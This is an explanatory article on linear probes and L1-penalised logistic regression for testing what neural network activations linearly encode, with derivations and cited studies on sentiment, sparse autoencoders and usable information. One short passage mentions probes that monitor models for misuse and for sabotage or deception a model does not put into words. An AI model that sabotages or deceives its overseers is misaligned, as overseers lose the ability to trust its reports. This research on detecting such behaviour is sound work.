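# L1-penalised logistic regression as a test of linearly decodable information

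## What is a linear probe, and what does it test?

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to test whether they predict some property of the input. To train one, a researcher runs the network on labelled inputs, saves the activations it produces part-way through, and fits the classifier to them. Training the probe does not change the network. If the classifier does well on inputs it was not fitted to, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to predict the property.

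Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method under this name for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Researchers soon applied it to language. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) place its most productive years between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested in a series of papers whether a layer's activations revealed syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length.

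Logistic regression is a common choice of classifier. Adding an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, sets many weights to exactly zero. The remaining weights show which few activations the prediction depends on, which is useful for researchers who want to look inside a network as well as test it.

### The representation and the attribute

Llama 3.1 8B is an open-weight language model from Meta. Given a one-sentence film review, it splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector of 4,096 numbers. Its 32 layers then run in turn, each adding its output to every token's vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The vector at a given layer and token position is a *representation* of the review, and each of its 4,096 entries is a *coordinate*. The *attribute* is the labelled property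 that the probe predicts. In this example, it is whether the reviewer liked the film, with 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. The labels come with the dataset, and the network never receives them.

Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment, among many others, in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*. They trained a logistic regression probe on the last token at layer 14, using 8,530 labelled sentences from the review site Rotten Tomatoes. The probe classified 91.8% of 1,066 new sentences correctly. Half of the sentences are positive, so guessing would score about 50%.

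The layer and the token position both affect a probe's result. In all three sizes of Llama that Di Palma and colleagues tried, the best probes of positive and negative sentiment reached about 90% in the middle layers. Researchers usually probe the last token, because in a model of this kind a token's vector depends only on the text up to and including that token, so only the last one can reflect the whole review. But averaging over all tokens can work better. With the smallest Llama and reviews from IMDB, logistic regression on the average scored 94.0%, while the best last-token probe scored 90.1%. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) suggests a reason. It found that in GPT-2 and Pythia, which are older and smaller models, information about sentiment collects at tokens within the text, such as commas and emotionally neutral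 nouns.

The statement "Llama represents sentiment" is too vague to test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim about linear representation is well-defined only relative to a particular model, location, feature and dataset.

### Logistic regression and its loss

Write x for the representation, with coordinates x₁ to x_d. The probe has one weight per coordinate and one further number b, the intercept. It computes a weighted sum and squeezes the result into a probability:

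z = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

p = sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the probability that the review is positive, and z is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). If coordinate j rises by one unit while the others stay fixed, the log-odds change by w_j. This raises p if w_j is positive, lowers it if w_j is negative, and has no effect if w_j is zero. The intercept is the log-odds when the weighted sum is zero, and it lets the probe account for one class being more common than the other.

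For example, suppose a representation has two coordinates, x = (1.0, 0.4), and the probe has w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −0.2. Then z = 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.1 and p = 0.75, so the probe predicts a positive review. The points where p equals one half form a flat surface through the space of representations. The vector w is perpendicular to that surface, which is why people call w a "sentiment direction". Changing b shifts the surface without tilting it.

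Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible. With n reviews, labels yᵢ and predictions pᵢ, the loss is

L(w, b) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for any given review. In the toy case, the loss is 0.29 if the review is positive and 1.39 if it is negative. Confident mistakes produce a large loss, such as 4.6 for a positive review assigned a probability of only 0.01. The loss is also convex in w and b, so a fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

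An L2 penalty adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to this loss, which shrinks the weights but rarely makes any of them zero. An L1 penalty instead uses the sum of their absolute values, which sets many of them exactly to zero.

### Splits and scores

Suppose a researcher has 400 reviews, each with 4,096 coordinates. A flat surface can almost always separate the positive reviews from the negative ones perfectly, even if someone has shuffled the labels. The probe's score on the reviews used to fit it is therefore nearly worthless, so researchers split their data into three parts. They fit the weights on the training set and use the validation set to compare settings, such as the strength of the penalty or the choice of layer. Once every choice is final, they compute the reported score on the test set.

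Di Palma and colleagues list a training set and a test set, but no validation set. They compared twelve kinds of classifier and six ways of combining tokens across the layers of each model, and the 91.8% above is one of the best results from that search. If they used the test set to choose the best results, the figure is somewhat too high. With 1,066 test sentences, the excess is probably a point or two. That is small compared with the 42-point lead over guessing, but it would matter when comparing layer 14 with layer 13.

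Near-duplicates also have to stay on the same side of the train-test split. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, built a dataset of 221 invented events, each told in eight styles, with a good and a bad outcome for each style. They kept all sixteen versions of an event in the same part of the data. Otherwise a classifier could have done well on the test set by recognising events from the training set, such as a restaurant booking.

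Three metrics are common:

- **Accuracy** is the share of test inputs that the probe classifies correctly, usually with p above one half counting as a "yes". If 90% of the reviews are positive, a probe that always answers "positive" scores 90%.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of the accuracy on positive inputs and the accuracy on negative ones. The same lazy probe scores 50%.
- **AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly drawn positive input gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one. It needs no cut-off, and 0.5 means that the ranking is no better than random. A probe with a badly placed intercept can have an excellent AUC and poor accuracy.

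### Probing the latents of a sparse autoencoder

A short list of non-zero weights is most useful when each coordinate means something by itself, and most coordinates in the residual stream probably do not. Tigges and colleagues found sentiment directions there that were spread over many coordinates. Researchers have therefore also probed the output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that converts a representation into a much longer vector and then reconstructs the original from it. The entries of the longer vector are called *latents*, and only a few are active for any given input. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one concept, so that they can match each of a probe's non-zero weights to a concept.

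Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether this helps. Their main experiments used Google's Gemma 2 9B and SAEs with between about 16,000 and a million latents. An automatic labelling method described one latent as responding to mentions of living rooms. For each task, they kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest class-mean difference, which is a latent's average value on inputs with the attribute minus its average on inputs without it. They then fitted L1-penalised logistic regression to those latents and compared it with several methods on the raw activations, including L2-penalised logistic regression.

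With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe scored best on the validation set for 14 of 113 datasets. Adding SAE probes to the researcher's options slightly lowered the average test AUC. SAE probes also gave no overall advantage with scarce data, unbalanced classes or noisy labels. The remaining reason to probe latents is therefore how easy the weights are to interpret, but Kantamneni and colleagues got many of the same insights from simpler baselines.

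### Why the classifier stays simple

A neural network would often predict an attribute at least as well as a weighted sum does, so the restriction to linear classifiers needs a defence. Alain and Bengio start from information theory. Let H(Y|A) be the uncertainty about a label Y that remains once one has seen A. If X is the input and A₁, A₂ and so on are the successive layers, then

H(Y|X) ≤ H(Y|A₁) ≤ H(Y|A₂) ≤ …

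Each layer works only from the output of the one before, so it can lose information about the label but never add any. Alain and Bengio argue that the layers are useful because they rearrange the information until the linear classifier at the end of the network can use it. For example, a photograph of a lion printed as hexadecimal code contains everything in the picture, but it doesn't help a person who needs to notice the lion. How well a linear classifier does at an intermediate layer therefore measures how far the rearrangement has progressed. They add that a probe with several layers would no longer have a convex loss.

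Another argument for linear probes, and the one people now usually have in mind, is that a more powerful classifier could compute the attribute itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation preserves everything in its input, a flexible enough classifier can learn any task from it, given enough examples. A high score would then reflect what the probe learned more than what the network computed. In their experiments on ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe predicted parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and a small neural network with 97.3%. They then gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary tag and trained both probes again. The neural network reached 92.8% accuracy on these meaningless labels and the linear probe 71.2%. The probes therefore differed greatly in how much they could memorise, despite their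 nearly identical scores on the real task. The linear probe still memorised a good deal, so using one reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

A linear probe can miss a useful property that a network encodes non-linearly, which is why some researchers prefer neural-network probes.

### What researchers use probes for

Much recent work uses probes to monitor language models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The monitored model already produces activations as it answers, so the only extra computation is running the probe. Their best probes, which were more elaborate than a single weighted sum, performed as well as a language model used as a monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and much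 of the paper is about fixing this. Google has since deployed misuse probes in Gemini.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) applies the method to sabotage and to deception that a model does not put into words. Its linear version fits a separate logistic regression at each of six layers, from about one third to nine tenths of the way through the model. Researchers also still use probes to locate attributes, as in the work on sentiment, and to test other interpretability tools, such as SAEs.

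### Three claims about a representation

Barez and colleagues urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network. Saying that a network "knows" or "represents" an attribute because a probe scores well conflates three claims that need different evidence.

**The information is present** means that some classifier, however complicated, could recover the attribute from the representation. This is a weak claim for the sentiment of a review, because the text already contains the sentiment and the network only has to preserve it.

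An attribute is linearly decodable if a weighted sum of the coordinates predicts it better than the class frequencies alone would. Information about an attribute can be present without being linearly decodable. In a toy experiment, Alain and Bengio took data that a linear classifier could sort almost perfectly and passed it through 32 layers of random, untrained weights. The probes' error rate climbed towards 50% with depth. In exact arithmetic, the last layer still determined every label, because random square matrices are almost always invertible and the function applied after each one was invertible too.

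Decodability is also a poor guide to how much of a representation the attribute accounts for. Du and colleagues subtracted the representation of each negative text from that of its matched positive text, and found an average direction that generalised well to new events. When they removed that direction, a median of 83% to 91% of the length of the individual differences remained, depending on the model and how they combined the tokens.

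**The model uses the information** if its output depends on it. A probe cannot establish this because it only observes activations. Testing it requires changing the representation inside the running model and checking whether the output changes. When Tigges and colleagues removed a sentiment direction while a model was classifying film reviews, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. In Pythia 1.4B, they also swapped the values along various directions between positive and negative phrases. Swapping along the direction from a logistic regression probe reversed the model's verdict in 16.8% of cases, compared with 53.5% for a direction trained specifically to change the output. The probe had found something that the model uses, but its direction, which was trained to predict sentiment, had much less effect on the output than the one trained to change it.

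## When is an attribute linearly decodable?

A linearly decodable attribute is one that a weighted sum predicts better than the class frequencies do, but "better" can mean several things, and some representations pass on one meaning and fail on another. Three definitions are in use:

- Perfect separation: a hyperplane, which is a flat surface w·x + b = 0, has every input with the attribute on one side and every other input on the other.
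- Above-chance accuracy: some hyperplane sorts the inputs more accurately than guessing.
- Lower expected loss: some linear probe has a lower cross-entropy loss, averaged over the whole population of inputs, than the best constant prediction. The best constant gives every input the same probability, equal to the share of positive inputs.

Perfect separation is too strict for most attributes of natural text. The probe that Di Palma and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B misclassified about 8% of new film reviews, but few people would conclude that sentiment can't be decoded from the model's representations. Choosing between the loss and accuracy definitions is harder. The loss definition matches what logistic regression minimises, but researchers usually report accuracy.

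### The equal-means theorem

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023), a paper on removing concepts from representations, gives an exact criterion for the loss definition by proving that no linear predictor has lower expected cross-entropy than the best constant if and only if all classes have the same mean representation. For a binary attribute, this means that the difference between the two class means is zero.

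The proof is short. Write π for the share of positive inputs, μ₁ and μ₀ for the mean representations of the positive and negative inputs, and E for an average over the population. The derivative of one input's loss with respect to its score z is p − y, so the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights is E[(p − y)x]. Start from the best constant, where w = 0 and p = π for every input. The derivative with respect to the intercept is zero there, and the gradient with respect to the weights is

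E[(π − y)x] = πE[x] − πμ₁ = π(1 − π)(μ₀ − μ₁)

If the means differ, this gradient is not zero, and a small step from w = 0 in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss, so some linear probe has a lower loss than the constant. If the means are equal, the gradient is zero. The loss is convex, so a point with zero gradient is a global minimum, and no choice of weights gives a lower loss than the constant.

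*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the theorem for any convex loss, subject to some technical conditions. One half of it follows from Jensen's inequality. A linear probe's average score over a class equals its score on the class's mean representation, and with a convex loss, replacing each score in a class with the class average never raises the average loss. If the two classes have the same mean representation, this replacement gives every example the same score, so a constant prediction does at least as well as the probe.

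In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) restate the theorem for attributes with any number of values. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The attributes were the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first. For each value of an attribute, they averaged the activations over all prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average. With unlimited data, the resulting vectors are all zero exactly when logistic regression can do no better than a constant prediction.

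With limited data, the vectors are almost never exactly zero, because two sample averages are almost never equal. The theorem also applies to samples, so a probe without a penalty will nearly always achieve some improvement on its training data, even for an attribute unrelated to the representation.

A difference in means also guarantees above-chance balanced accuracy. If we score each input by (μ₁ − μ₀)·x, the positive inputs have a higher average score than the negative ones, so there must be some cut-off that a larger share of positives than negatives exceeds. Classifying inputs above that cut-off as positive gives a balanced accuracy of more than 50%. Perfect separation guarantees a difference in means, because the separating classifier scores every positive input above zero and every negative input below.

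Ordinary accuracy doesn't fit this ordering when one class is rare. Suppose that 10% of inputs have an attribute, and that its probability is 5% when a certain coordinate is 0 and 20% when it is 1. A probe that uses the coordinate lowers the expected loss from 0.325 to 0.299. But no input is more likely than not to have the attribute, so always answering "no" is still the most accurate rule, and accuracy stays at 90%.

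### When the means hide the attribute

In the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, the inputs are four equally likely points in a plane. Those with the attribute are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those without it are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The label depends on whether the two coordinates have the same sign, and neither coordinate alone gives any information about the label.

The inputs are the four points (±1, ±1), and a point is positive when its two coordinates are equal. Both class means are (0, 0), so the ideal logistic probe has zero weights and gives every point a probability of one half. Yet the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 classifies 75% of the points correctly, because it separates (1, 1) from the other three and misclassifies only (−1, −1). No line classifies all four correctly. The two points in each class are opposites, so their linear scores w·x + b always add up to 2b, and the scores can't both be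 positive in one class and both negative in the other. The product x₁x₂ classifies all four correctly, because it is 1 for every positive point and −1 for every negative one.

Logistic regression fits the constant rather than the 75% rule because the rule's one mistake has a large loss. With z = x₁ + x₂ − 1, the three correct points have a loss of 0.31 each, but (−1, −1) has z = −3 and a loss of 3.05. The average is 1.00, compared with 0.69 for the constant. Dividing the weights and the intercept by ten makes the wrong prediction less confident and lowers the average to 0.697, which is still above the constant's 0.693.

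AUC can also disagree with the loss. Suppose a coordinate is 0 for every input without the attribute. For inputs with the attribute, it is 1 three times out of four and −3 otherwise. Both classes have a mean of zero, so an ideal logistic probe would ignore the coordinate, but ranking the inputs by it gives an AUC of 0.75. He et al. point out this gap. When the class means coincide, the optimal logistic probe gives every input the same score, so its AUC is 0.5 on the data used to fit it, though another linear score may have a higher AUC.

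Exactly equal means are unlikely in a real network, but something close to XOR does occur. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a GPT model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but a linear probe at the fourth layer distinguished the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. Colour is therefore the XOR of ownership and turn. A researcher who had probed only for colour could have concluded that the model tracked the board poorly.

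The choice of population also matters, because two groups can have equal means overall but different means within parts of the data. He and colleagues worked with embeddings of chest X-rays, which hospitals might share in place of the images. Patients with a collapsed lung are more likely than others to have a chest tube. Suppose that 75% of patients with a tube and 25% of those without one have a collapsed lung, and that some coordinate equals 1 for a tube and 0 for no tube, minus 2 if the lung has collapsed. The coordinate then averages −0.5 in both groups, so an ideal logistic probe for tubes gives every patient the same probability. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the coordinate is one higher for those with a tube, so a single cut-off within each diagnosis separates the two groups perfectly.

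Real embeddings behaved similarly. After He and colleagues equalised the two group means across the patients used for fitting, a classifier could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. They found the same in four vision models and 85 pairs of attributes of celebrity photographs. Restricting the dataset can therefore change whether an attribute is linearly decodable, even if the network and layer stay the same.

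### Why separating the training data proves nothing

All three definitions concern a population, and a researcher only has a sample. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many labellings of a sample a hyperplane can separate. Take N points in d dimensions in general position, which means that no hyperplane contains more than d of them. There are 2^N ways to divide the points into two labelled classes, and a hyperplane can separate

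2 × [ C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d) ]

of them, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. As long as N is no larger than d + 1, the formula gives 2^N, so a hyperplane can separate every labelling.

In the 4,096-dimensional activation space of Llama 3.1 8B, a linear classifier can separate any 4,097 points in general position, even if their labels are random. Requiring a score of +1 on each positive point and −1 on each negative one gives 4,097 linear equations in 4,097 unknowns (the 4,096 weights and the intercept). General position guarantees that these equations have a solution.

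With more than 4,097 points, a hyperplane can no longer separate every labelling, but it fails on very few at first. With 7,800 points, it can separate all but about four labellings in a million. With 8,194 points, which is 2(d + 1), it can separate exactly half.

Di Palma and colleagues had 8,530 training sentences, slightly more than that. If their representations were in general position, a hyperplane could separate only about one random labelling in 7,000. However, a hyperplane could almost certainly separate 7,800 of the randomly labelled sentences, and it would get about half of the other 730 right by chance. That gives roughly 96% training accuracy on random labels, higher than the 91.8% their probe scored on its test set.

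Using fewer coordinates greatly reduces the number of examples at which a hyperplane can separate half of all labellings. When Kantamneni and colleagues fitted a probe to 128 latents of a sparse autoencoder, that number was at most 258. It may be lower in practice, because latents are mostly zero and the points may not be in general position.

Perfect separation also causes a problem for fitting. If a hyperplane separates the training data, scaling up its weights and intercept together always lowers the training loss, so without a penalty the loss has no minimum.

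### Decodability and mutual information

Mutual information is the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, and one might hope to define what a representation encodes without mentioning hyperplanes at all. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed exactly that. If T is the attribute and R the representation, their measure is

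I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the attribute beforehand and H(T|R) is what remains once one has seen the representation. A probe's expected cross-entropy can't be lower than H(T|R). So H(T) minus the probe's loss is a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best probe they can find, however complex. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether an accurate probe reveals structure in the representation or has merely learned the task. On this view there is no difference between the two.

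Like Alain and Bengio, Pimentel and colleagues start from the fact that a layer can't add information about an attribute. They also assume that BERT, a language model from Google, never produces the same vector for two different sentences or positions. The assumption is mild, at least if one ignores rounding, because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors. Someone with unlimited computing power could then recover the sentence from its representations. The awkward consequence is that BERT's representations contain exactly as much information about the attribute as the sentence does.

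Pimentel and colleagues suggest that probing for linguistic properties may be poorly justified. They compared BERT with word representations that ignore context. For parts of speech, the information estimate for BERT was higher in only five of eleven languages. For labelling grammatical relations between words, it was higher in every language they analysed, but by at most 12%.

The argument is correct given its assumption, but most people who train probes want to know whether a simple model can extract the information, rather than whether it is present at all. Pimentel and colleagues themselves call for a more formal definition of "ease of extraction".

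Such a definition had appeared two months earlier. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to a predictive family V, the set of predictors that an observer may use. The only requirement is that the observer can always choose to ignore the input, which a linear probe does by setting its weights to zero. For a representation X and an attribute Y they define

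H_V(Y|X) = the lowest expected log loss of any predictor in V that sees X

H_V(Y|∅) = the lowest expected log loss of any predictor in V that sees nothing

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

V-information, or usable information, is H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X), the amount by which access to X lowers the best expected loss achievable with predictors in V. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only logistic probes, H_V(Y|∅) is the expected loss of the best constant prediction, so V-information is positive exactly when the attribute is linearly decodable in the sense of lower expected loss. By the equal-means theorem, this happens exactly when the class means differ.

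In the XOR example, the mutual information between the point and its label is one bit, the most a two-valued label allows, but the V-information for logistic probes is zero. The V-information rises to one bit if the probe can also use the product x₁x₂. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear code can have high mutual information with an attribute but low usable information about it.

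Processing can increase V-information. Xu and colleagues give the example of messages encrypted with RSA under a known public key. The encrypted text and the plain text have the same mutual information with any label, because unlimited computation could recover one from the other. But only the plain text is of much use to a human reader or any ordinary language-processing program. Decryption therefore increases the usable information, and a layer of a network can also do this.

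V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate from samples in high dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove that for a sufficiently limited family of predictors, the gap between the V-information estimated from a sample and its population value shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of examples. A richer family needs more examples for the same guarantee, which is consistent with what Cover's theorem implies about 4,096 coordinates.

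The drawback is that a researcher has to choose V, and the theory gives no reason to prefer hyperplanes. Researchers usually choose them because later parts of the network may also read the representation linearly.

### What a layer can change

Under all three definitions, replacing each representation x with x′ = Mx + c, where M is an invertible matrix, does not change whether an attribute is linearly decodable. Rotating the space and rescaling every coordinate to unit variance are both examples. For any probe on x with weights w, there is a probe on x′ that gives the same scores. Its weights are M⁻ᵀw, where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of M, and its intercept is adjusted for c. The class-mean difference becomes M(μ₁ − μ₀), which is zero only if it was zero before. However, the number of non-zero weights can change completely, which matters for an L1 penalty.

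A linear map that isn't invertible can stop an attribute from being linearly decodable by discarding the relevant direction. It can't make an attribute linearly decodable if it wasn't already, because any weighted sum of the map's outputs is also a weighted sum of the original coordinates.

Creating it takes a nonlinear step, and a very small one can be enough. Many networks use the function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Apply it to the XOR points with two units:

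h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ − 1)

The first ReLU output is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 elsewhere, and the second is 1 at (−1, −1) and 0 elsewhere. Their sum is 1 for every input with the attribute and 0 for every input without it, so a hyperplane now separates the classes. The sparse autoencoders that Makelov and colleagues used also have an encoder that applies a linear map followed by ReLU. A linear probe on their latents can therefore give different results from a linear probe on the representation.

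### Why networks form linear representations

Linear probes work for many attributes, though they would be much less useful if most attributes behaved like colour in the Othello model. Several researchers have tried to explain why they work for so many.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the transformer architecture makes attributes linearly decodable. Layers pass information through the residual stream, and some of the parts that read from it are linear. For example, an attention head copies information from one token to another through a fixed matrix, and the unembedding matrix turns the last representation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If such a part reads an attribute from a representation x as a weighted sum w·x, only the component of x along w can affect the result. The attribute must therefore appear along the same direction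 in every context. "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower", for instance, would share a direction for France.

The theorem assumes that each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the attention matrices and the unembedding are linear maps on that stream, all positions share the same parameters, and a linear layer computes the final scores. Saurez and colleagues say that GPT-2 and Llama satisfy these assumptions. But both models also normalise the residual stream before applying these matrices, a nonlinear step that the assumptions omit.

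A larger limitation is that the theorem covers only "communicable" features, and a feature counts as communicable only if a linear interface can recover it. So the theorem describes the geometry of linearly decodable attributes but doesn't show that sentiment, or any other attribute, has to be one of them. A transformer's feed-forward layers also apply a nonlinear function after their first matrix. Two of their units could read an XOR attribute, as in the ReLU example, so the network can use attributes that no hyperplane separates.

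A model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than coordinates in its residual stream, so tokens can't all have perpendicular directions. In their second argument, Saurez and colleagues claim that the best solution is to build each token's direction from a smaller set of shared ones, such as one for each attribute that several tokens have in common. This assumes that only a few attributes are active in any context, since otherwise the shared directions would interfere with each other.

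One experiment tested the role of linear readouts by training a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 with a small neural network in place of the usual linear output layer. The model reached about 95% validation accuracy, while a linear probe on the same representations reached about 20%. With some random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too. A network with a nonlinear output layer can evidently solve the task without making the answer easy to decode linearly. Guessing among the 97 possible answers would score about 1%, so the answer was still linearly decodable at 20% by the accuracy definition, though much less so than the network's own performance would suggest.

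Another test was whether a word's own representation points in the direction of its concept. In Llama 3 8B, the representation of a class name, such as the name of a country, was closer to descriptions of that class than to descriptions of other classes in 86% to 98% of attention heads, depending on the dataset. This is good evidence for shared directions in those datasets, but it doesn't show that the architecture causes them.

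Others attribute linear structure to training. Jiang and colleagues argued in 2024 that next-token prediction and the tendencies of gradient descent together favour it. Lee and colleagues object that this result, like related theorems by Park and colleagues, applies only to the last layer. Both results rely on defining the model's output as a function of the final representation multiplied by the unembedding, so they establish nothing about earlier layers. For sentiment, however, probes and interventions work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end.

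Lee and colleagues also distinguish a strong hypothesis, that networks represent all features as linear directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features this way. There are counterexamples to the strong version. GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, and GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent the numbers they add along a spiral. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because finding one feature that isn't represented linearly doesn't show whether other features are.

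When a representation arranges the days of the week in a circle, a linear probe can still separate the days perfectly by some attributes, but not by others. A straight line can cut any single day off from the other six, or the weekend off from the working week, but it can't cut Monday, Wednesday and Friday off from the rest, because other days lie between them on the circle.

The training data also appears to matter. Lee and colleagues' survey includes only one empirical analysis of when the hypothesis holds, by Merullo and colleagues (2025), who studied GPT-J and OLMo 7B. They found linear representations for relations whose two terms often occur together in text, such as a country and its capital, but none for rarer pairings, such as a company and its chief executive.

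## What does the L1 penalty change?

With a strong L1 penalty, a probe does well only if a few coordinates are enough to predict the attribute. This is a narrower test than linear decodability, and its result depends on the coordinate system the researcher uses. Rotating a representation never changes whether an attribute is linearly decodable, but it can raise an L1-penalised probe's accuracy from 50% to nearly 100%.

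### The objective

To fit the probe, the Python library scikit-learn looks for the weights w and the intercept b that minimise

C Σᵢ ℓᵢ + Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where ℓᵢ is the cross-entropy loss on training example i. The documentation for scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* defines C as the inverse of the penalty's strength, so a smaller C means a stronger penalty. With the SAGA solver, the penalty doesn't apply to the intercept. For an L2 penalty, the second term is ½ Σⱼ wⱼ² instead.

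The first term sums the loss over examples rather than averaging it, so if a researcher collects ten times as much data and keeps C the same, the penalty is in effect ten times weaker.

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, describes an equivalent problem of minimising the loss while keeping the sum of the absolute weights within a limit B. Every solution for some C is also the solution for some B. We can think of the probe as dividing a fixed total weight among the coordinates.

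### Why weights become exactly zero

At the minimum, no small change to a weight can lower the objective. The effect of a small change depends on the residuals yᵢ − pᵢ, which measure how far each prediction is from its label. For coordinate j, let

gⱼ = Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢⱼ

This is large when the coordinate tends to be high on inputs whose probability is too low, and low on inputs whose probability is too high. Raising wⱼ slightly lowers the loss term by C gⱼ per unit of weight. Moving a weight away from zero adds exactly 1 to the penalty per unit. The conditions for a minimum are therefore:

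- C gⱼ = 1 if wⱼ is positive
- C gⱼ = −1 if wⱼ is negative
- |C gⱼ| ≤ 1 if wⱼ is zero
- Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0 for the intercept

Because the objective is convex, any weights and intercept that meet all of these conditions are a global minimum.

The third condition produces the zeros. A coordinate can be somewhat useful for predicting the label and still have a weight of exactly zero, as long as moving the weight away from zero would reduce the loss term by less than it would increase the penalty. Under an L2 penalty, the condition is wⱼ = C gⱼ for every coordinate. The slope of wⱼ² is zero at wⱼ = 0, so a small weight adds almost no penalty, and a weight is zero only if gⱼ is exactly zero, which almost never happens on real data.

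To see the penalty's effect, suppose a probe with one coordinate is fitted to 100 positive and 100 negative inputs. The coordinate is 1 for a share q of the positive inputs and −1 for the rest, with the signs reversed for the negative inputs. Without a penalty, the fitted probe assigns probability q to the class the coordinate indicates. With an L1 penalty, solving C g = 1 gives a probability of q − 1/(nC), or one half if that is larger. If n is 200 and C is 0.02, then 1/(nC) is 0.25, and the fitted weights are as follows.

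| q | No penalty | L2 penalty | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The L1 penalty removes the coordinate when q is 0.70, even though a probe that used it would be right 70% of the time. When q is 0.80, the probe assigns a probability of only 0.55 to a class that is correct 80% of the time. Its accuracy is still 80%, because any positive weight gives the same predictions here, but its loss is much higher than it needs to be.

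### The entry rule

The same conditions say how strong the penalty has to be to set every weight to zero. If all the weights are zero, the intercept condition makes every pᵢ equal to the share of positive examples, which is one half when the classes are balanced. Each class then has n/2 examples. Write δⱼ for the class-mean difference of coordinate j in the training data. Then

gⱼ = Σᵢ (yᵢ − ½) xᵢⱼ = (n/4) δⱼ

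and the condition |C gⱼ| ≤ 1 becomes

|δⱼ| ≤ 4/(nC)

The best probe's weights are all zero exactly when this holds for every coordinate, and the probe then gives every input a probability of one half. As C rises from zero, the coordinate with the largest class-mean difference is the first to get a non-zero weight.

The equal-means theorem follows from the same gradient. Without a penalty, a linear probe can improve on a constant whenever the class means differ. With an L1 penalty, the means must differ by more than 4/(nC) in at least one coordinate, no matter how many coordinates have smaller differences.

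With unbalanced classes, the threshold is 1/(nCπ(1 − π)), where π is the share of positive examples. If 10% are positive, the threshold is about 11/(nC), nearly three times the 4/(nC) for balanced classes. Weighting the examples so that both classes count equally brings it back to 4/(nC).

scikit-learn has a function that calculates where the probe stops being empty. The documentation for scikit-learn's *sklearn.svm.l1_min_c* guarantees a non-empty model for any C above the value it returns. The code, written by Losi, in *_bounds.py*, labels the classes +1 and −1, multiplies each coordinate by the labels and adds up the results. For logistic regression, it then divides 2 by the largest absolute total. With balanced classes, that total is n/2 times the largest class-mean difference, so the answer agrees with the entry rule. With unbalanced classes, the function treats the intercept as one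 more penalised coordinate. Its bound then doesn't apply exactly to a probe whose intercept is free.

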